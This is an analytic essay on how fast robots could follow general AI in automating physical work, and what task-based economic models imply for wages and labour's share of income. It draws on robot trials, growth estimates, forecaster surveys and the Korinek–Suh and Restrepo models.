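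Revenue can also overstate how much labour machines replace. Palihapitiya rightly cites Intuitive, whose surgical robots brought in about $10 billion last year, as proof that buyers already pay for machines built for one job. But a surgeon controls Intuitive's instruments throughout the operation, so most of that money pays for better surgery rather than for replacing labour.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of robots doing a whole job in an ordinary setting. Waymo's cars drive themselves on unmodified streets, which places driving at the top of Anthropic's scale. But a working taxi service does not show that the cars cost less than human drivers, because a company can run one at a loss to gain customers and experience.

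Homes are harder for robots. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, published results from 30 homes that its robots had never entered, where they had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. The robots completed 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes strict rules. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. But the robots had already practised all three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new. If the chores were equally hard and failures were independent, a robot asked to do all three would finish them on about 18% of visits. That is far too unreliable for an owner to leave the robot unattended, and Figure reported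 the results itself.

Figure's gain from recordings of people is more impressive than the success rate itself. The model had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people moving and handling things. An otherwise identical model, trained on the same data for the three chores but without Index, completed only 9% of trials. Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day, while the robot datasets of the mid-2010s held a few thousand hours at most. The shortage of data for physical work is easing quickly, at least for movements that a robot can learn by watching people.

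Figure's new model also started from random settings and learned from Index alone, whereas its predecessor started from a ready-made vision-language model. This slightly weakens the argument that robots depend on progress in cognitive AI. If developers can train capable robots from recordings of human movement, robots could keep improving even if reasoning models stalled, which premise 1 of the control argument requires.

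Other evidence points towards dependence. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6's Astra model, which OpenAI did not build specifically for robots, beat leading specialised robot models at handling objects. In the paper's own simulations, however, general models often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though it and the other models were nearly always safe when given the same situations as text. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so 30% is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen in a real home. But the difference between the text and simulation results shows that a good score on written questions is poor evidence of competence in a physical setting.

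Language models are already much better at the desk work in robotics. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks with a four-legged robot that teams of Anthropic employees had tried in August 2025. Without human help, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at everything the teams had completed. The best Claude model available in August 2025 had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Automating this work could shorten the months engineers spend installing robots, even while the robots remain clumsy.

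### The same measures for cognitive work

Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can take on about 80% of working time to some degree. Subtracting the 34% exposed to robots leaves about 46% exposed only to language models. The best models also do things that almost no worker can, such as proving new theorems. Cognitive automation is therefore ahead in what it can do in at least some settings, but the lead is smaller than it seems when models that prove new theorems are compared with robots that leave beds half made.

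For software, controlled conditions are short tasks with clear instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a person would need for the task increases. The report therefore adjusts its estimate of how much of each occupation Claude can do to account for how often Claude succeeds and how much each task matters to the job. If Claude appeared able to do 80% of an occupation's tasks but succeeded at only 60% of those, the estimate could fall to 48%. Models have improved since January, so the report's success rates will need updating, but the method can be reused.

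Cost is a much smaller obstacle for cognitive automation than for robots, because a company doesn't have to buy a machine for each worker it replaces. Suppose a report takes an employee two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. A model drafts it for $1, the employee spends 20 minutes checking it, and one draft in four is so bad that the employee starts again. The average cost is $1 + $20 + $30, or $51. In this example the model would save money even if four drafts in five failed, provided the employee always noticed, whereas a robot that dropped four parts in five would be useless on a production line.

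Checking AI agents' work can become time-consuming at scale. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive AI agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Anthropic is an unusual employer, but others may also run short of time for checking as they use more agents.

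AI use lags well behind what AI can do. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that language models could in theory handle 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Anthropic observed its own models being used for 33%. About 30% of workers had no exposure. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also found less AI use in workplaces than the industry's claims suggest (Potts, 2026, *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*). The 33% figure dates from March and covers one company's models, so it probably understates current use.

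### What has happened to young workers' jobs

If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, the effect should be visible in employment data. The evidence so far is mixed, and the clearest signs are among people at the start of their careers.

In 2025 Stanford researchers found a 13% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the most AI-exposed jobs, as Fortune (2025) reported. A relative decline does not necessarily mean that employment in those jobs fell. If it stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 115, that would also be a 13% relative decline.

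Anthropic's March 2026 study combined a government list of tasks with data on Claude use, which helps to separate jobs where people use AI from jobs where they merely could. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches AI ‘Job Disruption’ Tracker to Monitor Automation Risk* reports that the study found an effect on unemployment that was "indistinguishable from zero", but early signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Both can be true, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who takes another job or goes back to university doesn't appear in the unemployment figures. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic has itself been recruiting for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

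Pay may be changing before employment does. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% among service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. The method assumes that pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. That is a strong assumption for years when much else in the economy was changing, and the decline among service workers is so large that it is hard to attribute to chatbots alone. Edlich and Slok both work for Apollo, an investment firm. Their result is a reason to track wages as well as job counts, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the difference.

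The record for manual jobs is longer. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment have fallen more in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that official US projections still show demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks growing through 2035. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began using five outside measures to sort occupations into four levels of AI exposure, so anyone can now check whether employment is changing differently across those levels.

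### The work that machines have already taken

All these indexes understate physical automation relative to cognitive automation, because they count only tasks that people still do for pay. Where a robot became much cheaper than a person years ago, as in spot welding car bodies, most firms have already switched, and the task has dropped out of the count. Some of the 0.3% is therefore work that firms have not yet got round to automating, and the figure would be small even if robots had already taken over a great deal of work. Language models are too new for firms to have adjusted in the same way, so the indexes still include much of the office work that these models could do cheaply.

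Premise 1 looks different after allowing for this. If we count from the first looms, machines did take over much physical work before any AI was general. But that happened over two centuries, as people moved into other jobs, many of them in offices, and it isn't evidence that machines will soon take over the physical work that remains. Robots can do about a quarter of that remaining work in ordinary settings, and less than 1% of it at a lower cost than people. As of late 2026, cognitive work is being automated before the remaining physical work, with driving and warehouse work as the main exceptions.

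## How to estimate the gap between general AI and general-purpose robots

AI is automating office and research work first, so we need to estimate how long robots will take to catch up. For this estimate, the gap starts when AI can do essentially all the work a person could do through a computer, and ends when machines do most of the physical work people now do for pay.

How long the gap between general AI and general-purpose robots lasts depends on whether general AI would know what machines to build and how to run them, how fast factories could make them, and what would slow their adoption.

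### What the machines would have to do

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed case for a short gap. Binder argues that remote jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. An AI with all of these abilities could learn to operate a machine much as people do. People are usually passable after a few hours at the controls and proficient after some months.

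The argument is weakest on real-time control. Few remote jobs require a reaction within a tenth of a second, so an AI could be an excellent engineer but too slow to catch a falling cup. Binder suggests pairing it with a smaller, faster model, a setup many current robots use.

Binder estimates how much of the work needs a body by imagining an economy whose only purpose is to produce more machines. Binder uses American data to identify the occupations this economy would need, splits them into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.

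| What the work requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the task disappears, or only a remote worker | about 53% |
| Operating a vehicle or a machine such as a crane | 6% |
| Inspecting or measuring things | 8% |
| Movement and dexterity in factories | about 16.5% |
| Movement and dexterity outdoors, for example on building sites | about 10.5% |
| Movement and dexterity in maintenance and repair jobs | about 6% |

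About a third of the work therefore needs movement and dexterity, and half of that is in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but they cannot cope with surprises. A general AI could notice a jammed part and direct the arm to clear it. Outdoor construction is less orderly, but most of it is coarse, heavy work that people already do with machines.

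Repair is the hardest part, because every breakdown is different and the broken thing is often in a cramped space. Binder suggests avoiding much of this difficulty by designing equipment in modules, so that a robot can swap out a faulty module and fix it on a bench. Binder guesses that a few percent of the tasks would be impossible to automate today, mainly routing floppy cables and working by feel, such as plugging in a connector hidden behind a panel.

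These percentages, though, describe an economy with no nurses, cooks or teachers, because building machines doesn't require them. The table helps estimate how soon machines could multiply without human help, but it is a poor guide to when they could take over most physical jobs. Anthropic's index gave nursing a low score even in highly controlled settings. A country could have factories that build more factories while millions of its people still earned a living caring for the elderly.

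### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks robot makers are going about dexterity the wrong way. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025), and recordings of people's movements capture nothing of what those receptors sense.

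Binder agrees that no robot hand comes close to a human one, but doubts that most work needs a hand that good. People with numbed fingertips grip too hard and fumble, but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable. Since the late 1940s, operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators.

Remote control can also test a robot's body separately from its software. If a person can do a job through the robot, the body is good enough and only the control software is missing. People have used remotely controlled humanoids to load dishwashers and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily. Binder found no such demonstrations of heavy work like digging or using power tools.

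These examples show that crude hands can do a lot when a human mind controls them. They are less informative about speed, which matters because a robot that works at a quarter of a person's pace has to cost a quarter as much to compete. The hook also gives its wearer some feedback, through the pull of the cable on the shoulder. Binder's reply is therefore convincing for factories, where tools can be bolted onto an arm, but weaker for repairs in old buildings.

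Brooks's essay is also less pessimistic than its title suggests. It predicts that there will be plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though they will look like neither today's models nor people. If so, the need for better hands might delay physical automation by some years, but probably not by several decades.

### People working under AI direction

AI can change physical work before robots are ready, by directing human workers. "The Industrial Explosion", a Forethought paper by Hadshar and Davidson, predicts that this stage will give way to factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually to nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. The first stage needs no new robots, so it could begin almost as soon as the AI is good enough.

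The paper estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, because the AI would coach everyone towards the level of the best. Better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs and switched. The product is twelve, which the paper rounds down to ten.

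Doubling the physical workforce would be hard, because physical tasks already take up 46% of American working time and doubling them would leave only 8% for everything else. Moving half of the time now spent on other work to physical tasks would increase physical work about 1.6-fold. The threefold gain for firms is also doubtful, because the best firms often have newer equipment, which good instructions cannot replace. The paper makes some allowance for this. If the gain for firms is 1.5-fold instead of threefold, the total is 2 × 1.5 × 1.6, or nearly fivefold.

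Even a fivefold increase would be enormous, and it could shorten or lengthen the interval. AI-directed workers could build robot factories faster. But if each worker produced twice as much for the same pay, a robot would have to do the same work at half the cost to be worth buying. People might also refuse to work under AI direction. A later section considers who would hold power if they accepted.

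### How soon a robot pays for itself

Hadshar and Davidson's simplest estimate of how fast robots could multiply starts with an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would work three times as many hours. With excellent AI control, it might also do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn back its price in five months.

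However, the $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year or two, the number of factories would have to double as well, and each batch of robots would have to pay for them much sooner. Let *f* be the factory's share of the robot's price and *T* the doubling time in years. Robots earn enough to double when

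240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 10/*T*]

If the factory accounts for 16% of the price, *T* is one year. At 50% it is about 1.6 years, and at 100% it is two years. This matches the one to two years Hadshar and Davidson reach by rougher reasoning. They say robots would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8, but the error barely changes the result. They then reduce the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and other office workers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

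The result depends more on the assumptions about the robot than on the algebra. JPMorgan estimates that current humanoids work at half a person's pace. At that pace, a robot running two shifts does $40,000 of work a year and takes two and a half years to earn back $100,000, not counting any extra factory costs. The value of its work would also fall as robots became common, because they would compete with each other.

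The paper checks its answer against American manufacturing, which it says produced "$2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital". Both figures should be in trillions, since the industry employs around 13 million people and $2.6 billion would be only $200 for each of them. The error doesn't change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio of capital to output and is about two years (5.4/2.6). The paper's summary table also has both of its formulas upside down. A doubling time is the cost of the equipment divided by what it produces in a year, and anyone who followed the table would turn the five-month payback into 2.4 years.

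Both estimates also assume that robots' owners put everything they earn into more robots. In a reply to a reader, a co-author of Forethought's paper pointed out that people today reinvest only about 20% of output and consume the rest. If that continued, a one-year doubling time would become five years.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Binder, reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. It uses input-output tables for 398 American industries, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. It combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

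The calculation finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work and nobody consumed anything. With a single industry it would be simple. Suppose factories worth $100 produce $90 of goods a year, of which $20 goes into materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines. That leaves $60 for building new factories, so the industry grows at 60% a year. With many industries, the condition is

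*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of each industry's yearly output, and the tables *A*, *D* and *B* hold the materials, the replacement of worn-out equipment and the stock of equipment needed per dollar of output. The growth rate is *g*, and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible *g*.

Binder then makes the assumptions more realistic one by one. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times in years.

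| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The often-repeated figure of yearly doubling is for an economy in which people consume nothing beyond what production needs. When they consume part of the output, doubling takes two to three years.

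The price of robots also matters more than Binder's later summary suggests. In the series, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing labour takes ten times as much computing, yet Binder writes in the summary that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. The standard case assumes a $30,000 robot, but even $300,000 is less than Agility expects its next robot to cost over five years.

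Growth would also start more slowly, because today's economy produces too few of the things needed to build factories. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output and would have to reach about 17%. In Binder's simulation of this shift, electricity output takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for better production methods, which reduces the long-run doubling time to between four and eight months.

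How much people invest at the start matters surprisingly little. Binder shows this with a simplified economy in which investors put a share *s* of national income into an automated sector every year. If that sector grows at rate *g* and needs *k* dollars of equipment per dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g* years

With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, investing 13% of income gives a wait of about 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% gives about 12.5. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, because the automated sector soon pays for its own growth. This holds only if the sector can run without people from the beginning.

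### What could slow the machines down

The Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and gives the highest growth rate that the equipment would allow. It does not estimate how likely growth is to reach that rate.

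Binder's main reason for expecting people to try is competition. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's output after two years. Regulation in one country would also push factories into another. But this argument holds only if governments care enough about industrial output to accept very low consumption, as they might in an arms race. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all the goods otherwise, and the best answer in the comments was also an arms race.

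Another reader suspected that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because the factories that make them are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. Chips could still be the bottleneck even if they make up a small share of the cost, because one missing part can stop a production line.

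Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because displaced workers could do the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. That assumes the leftover work can be combined into full-time jobs. Suppose robots do 99% of the work of ten people at a remote mine. The remainder is a tenth of one person's job, but somebody still has to be at the mine when it comes up, so the owner cuts the workforce by 90% rather than 99%.

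### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by forty years

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about driverless cars and delivery robots for years, raised the problem of scattered tasks. In Asterisk's debate on self-sufficient AI, Ajeya Cotra says AI that can sustain and expand its own population without people will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never does.

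One disagreement is over whether robots mainly need better hardware or better AI to control it. Cotra thinks the AI is the bigger problem, as she believes it was for driverless cars. If she is right, general AI would quickly make robots useful, and factories already build thousands of humanoids a year. Lee thinks robots' hands are also far from good enough and that balance remains a problem.

Lee considers repairs even more important. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a prototype robot may need fixing after a few days. In Hadshar and Davidson's payback calculation, a robot does about $4,600 of work a week, so it would never earn back its price if weekly repairs cost more than that. A robot that worked a single shift at an ordinary worker's pace would earn only about $770 a week, and one worn-out elbow motor could cancel the whole benefit.

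They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take decades to restart the chip plants, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings keep a particular machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable AI could also work out a lot by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip plants than for the many small suppliers further up the supply chain, because automating chip plants is more profitable.

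Cotra suggested an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do whatever the robots cannot. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything at a competitive cost, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors all over the world.

They disagree less about manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee expects the step from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years. If factories built 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would pass 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17, so Lee's estimate already allows for roughly yearly doublings. Most of his 50 years must come before this scale-up, while engineers are still trying to build a robot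 that is cheap, durable and dexterous.

This makes the disagreement easier to test. Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still nowhere near that widespread. Lee says he would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if cheap humanoids that run for months without repair go on sale in the next few years. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines failed to take over more of the steps in making chips and electricity.

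### When the interval might start

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a large survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides estimates for the start of the interval. It asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

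These dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance that it happens by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%), and would pass 50% only around 2057.

The experts probably underestimate the speed of progress, however. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Other groups also give very different forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?*, half of the 421 mostly junior forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, apparently including physical work.

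The dates for general AI and general-purpose robots have to come from the same forecaster. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI by about 2036, while the surveyed experts expect AI to master non-physical work by 2050. Subtracting one date from the other would put the robots 14 years before the intelligence that is supposed to run them. Lee's comments imply a gap of at least a decade, while Cotra expects companies to automate physical and non-physical work in parallel, which leaves room for only a few years.

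Using forecasts about robots also requires checking exactly what they count. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that, before 2030, a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000. Such a robot could still be too slow or fragile to replace a worker.

### A range for the interval

A rough estimate can start from the number of robots needed. The United States has about 160 million workers, and 46% of working time is physical, which is equivalent to about 74 million full-time jobs. Suppose robots have to do half of that, and that each robot does one person's work by running two shifts at half a person's pace. That requires 37 million robots. Ignoring those that wear out, the time needed to build them would be:

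| Robots built in the first year | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 years | 21 years |
| 1 million | 5 years | 8 years |

Doubling every two years has precedents. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all grew at about that rate. The table shows that the starting level of production matters even more than the growth rate. If factories were making a million humanoids a year when general AI arrived, the interval could be less than half as long as if they were making 10,000.

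Engineers could solve some of the remaining problems with robot hands while factories were already producing cruder robots for easier jobs. Repairs, safety rules and scattered tasks would add time. If general AI arrives within the next few years, a reasonable estimate is that general-purpose robots would follow 5 to 25 years later, most likely after somewhat more than ten. That is much shorter than the eighty years in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, but long enough for land, factories and computing power to change owners.

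If general AI comes later, the gap should be shorter, because robots will keep improving in the meantime. If it arrives in 2050, companies will have had more than two decades to build robots, collect data from them and redesign workplaces. Machines might by then be doing much of today's physical work, and premise 1 of the control argument could be true in its ordinary sense. Anyone who defends that premise therefore has to expect both that general AI will come late and that robots will improve quickly.

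## How to model wages and capital income when tasks are automated one by one

Premise 3 of the control argument is that workers lose bargaining power and income to owners. Economists usually study the loss of income with a task-based model, in which production requires many different tasks and machines can do more of them over time. The basic version treats all tasks alike, whether or not they need a body, and is simple enough to work through with a calculator.

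### Many tasks, some of them automated

Suppose production requires a large number of equally important tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a fraction *I*. There are *K* machines and *L* workers, and a machine gets as much done as a person at any task it can do at all. If machines take all the tasks they can, each automated task gets *K*/*I* machines and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *I*) workers. Total output is

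*Y* = (*K*/*I*)^*I* × (*L*/(1 − *I*))^(1 − *I*)

The formula multiplies the tasks together instead of adding them, so neglecting one task lowers the value of all the others. For example, a restaurant gains little from hiring a second chef if nobody washes the plates.

In a competitive market, firms pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, which here is (1 − *I*) × *Y*/*L*. Workers therefore receive a fraction 1 − *I* of all income, and the owners of the machines receive *I*. With four machines and one worker, the results are:

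| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Earnings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.18 | 1.74 | 80% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 3.41 | 2.05 | 60% | 0.34 |
| 60% | 4.50 | 1.80 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |

A wage of 1 is what a person could produce with no machines at all.

Automation pushes the wage up by raising output, because plentiful machines take over tasks that used scarce labour, and pushes it down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Increasing the share of tasks automated from 20% to 40% raises output by 57% and cuts labour's share of income by a quarter, so the wage rises by 18%. Going from 40% to 60% raises output by 32% and cuts labour's share by a third, so the wage falls by 12%.

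At 80%, four machines cover four-fifths of the tasks and one person covers the last fifth, so a machine earns as much as a person. If engineers then find ways to automate more tasks, firms save nothing by using them, because they would have to take machines away from other tasks. Output stays at 5 and the wage at 1. Labour's share stays at one-fifth instead of falling to zero with 1 − *I*, because people now work alongside machines on tasks that either could do. Further automation always stops affecting output and wages once *I* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*).

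With more machines per worker, the wage starts to fall later and falls much further. With 40 machines per worker, the wage is about 7.2 when machines can do 60% of the tasks, four times as high as with four machines per worker. Under full automation, the wage is 1 regardless of the number of machines, because a worker is then equivalent to one more machine.

The level of automation that maximises wages also depends on the number of machines per worker. With four machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines do 42% of the tasks and labour's share is 58%. With 40, it peaks when machines do 67% of the tasks and labour's share is 33%. *Resolving the automation paradox*, by the economist David Autor and B.N. Kausik, proves a general version of this, in which the wage-maximising labour share depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that labour's share is above that level in all twelve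 rich countries it covers, and that a 1% fall in the share would raise average American wages by 2.4%.

The estimate is less reliable than the theorem because it depends heavily on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would make that logarithm negative and most likely reverse the result, even though the economy would be the same. The toy model avoids this problem by defining one machine as whatever does the work of one person, but no official statistic counts capital that way.

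### The race between automation and investment

So far we have held the number of machines fixed while technology improved. In reality, automation attracts investment. In the table, earnings per machine triple as automation goes from 40% to 80%, which gives investors a reason to build more machines, and wages depend on whether they build them fast enough.

The model shows how many machines it would take to stop the wage falling below 2.05:

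| Tasks machines can do | Machines needed per worker |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 99% | 204 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

When few tasks are left to people, halving that number roughly doubles the stock of machines needed to keep wages from falling. Workers therefore keep their pay if the stock of machines doubles at least as fast as the remaining human tasks halve.

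Suppose investors keep building machines until each one earns only 0.25 a year. At 60% automation, there would be 48 machines per worker and a wage of 8. At 80%, there would be about 4,100 machines per worker and a wage of 256. Full automation would still bring the wage down to 1. Even a long and very fast rise in wages is therefore no evidence that they will stay high when machines can do the last tasks.

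### How hard the remaining tasks are

Korinek and Suh build their scenarios around this race. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum computation machines can handle per task grows exponentially at a steady rate. How quickly people run out of work then depends on how tasks are distributed along this scale.

If there is a most complex task, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines can do it within a finite time, and wages then collapse however much people save. If the distribution of task complexity instead has an endless tail of ever harder tasks, some human work always remains. Machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining work each year, and that percentage is smaller when the tail is thicker.

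An endless tail is not enough to protect wages. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital eventually grows by 18% a year in a highly automated economy, which means doubling about every four years. Their formulas then give these results:

| Yearly fall in the tasks left to people | Time for those tasks to halve | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% a year |
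| 9% | 8 years | 18% a year |
| 12% | 6 years | 12% a year |
| More than 18% | less than 4 years | none, after a collapse |

At automation rates up to 9%, faster automation is good for workers, because capital is plentiful and the only limit is the number of tasks it can do. Above 9%, wages keep rising but more slowly than output, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition gives this limit as one, which must be a slip.) Above 18%, automation permanently outpaces investment.

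Wages can also collapse well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh's simulated economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce at 82% automation, since 4.6/5.6 is 0.82. In their scenario with full automation after 5 years, wages collapse after about 3 years, by about 64% on their starting values.

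When one task can't easily make up for another, wages collapse later but more suddenly, which gives workers much less warning. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 in the formula for *Y*, but Korinek and Suh assume it is lower. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 83% of the tasks, then drop by 85% before automation reaches 91%. With the formula for *Y* and the same capital, wages would peak at only 54% automation and then fall more gradually, by about 69%.

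A wage collapse need not be permanent. In another scenario, a burst of progress automates a large part of the work within a few years but leaves a long tail of tasks that are harder to automate. Wages collapse, but investment continues, and by around year 9 enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. This could describe AI taking over office work quickly and then stalling.

Korinek and Suh also try changing the assumptions:

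- If land or minerals account for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years even at the slow pace of automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Fixed resources limit how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually wins the race.
- If machines also automate research, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again after collapsing, because even a worker who is worth no more than a machine benefits when machines become more productive.
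- If a government slows automation to maximise wage growth, it would start holding technology back in year 14 of the 20-year scenario. Wages then keep rising, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek are less worried about natural resources. They put the resource share of income below 5%, with no clear rise, and think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

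They also point out that we cannot work out from the data how far wages would fall, because statistics on output and pay do not separate how many tasks people do from how good they are at them. Suppose a person gets three times as much done as a machine at every task. With four machines per worker, the wage would then peak at about 4.2 and end at 3, a fall of 29% instead of 51%. The 64% fall in Korinek and Suh's simulation is therefore an illustration. There is better support for wages rising and then falling than for the size of the fall, but that pattern also depends on automation outpacing investment.

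### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Korinek and Suh assume that a task is either possible or impossible for machines. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that general AI can do any work, including physical work, given enough computing power. Automation then depends on whether using computers is worthwhile.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work does not have to expand, though people may value it highly. It might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. Restrepo's July 2025 draft called it accessory work, which conveys the idea better.

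As computing power grows, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do it alongside them. If only people could do some of this work, a fixed number of workers would hold back an ever larger economy, and using computers for that work would be enormously profitable. People may also keep some supplementary work, because so many of them are already available for it that automating it would waste computing power.

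Once computers can do a worker's job, the wage depends on what it would cost to replace the worker. If the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $15, no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than $15 an hour. Computers also produce the goods that the wage buys, and each added unit of computing raises output by the same amount. The wage therefore settles at a fixed quantity of goods, rather than falling to zero, while the economy keeps growing.

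Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero even though pay stays positive. In the long run, labour's share cannot exceed human workers' share of all computing power. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, given software as capable and efficient as the brain. There are about 8 billion people, so the chips' computing power would have to grow 800-fold before this limit fell to a half. That would take about eight years at the recent pace of one doubling every ten months. After another five years, the limit would be about 1.5%.

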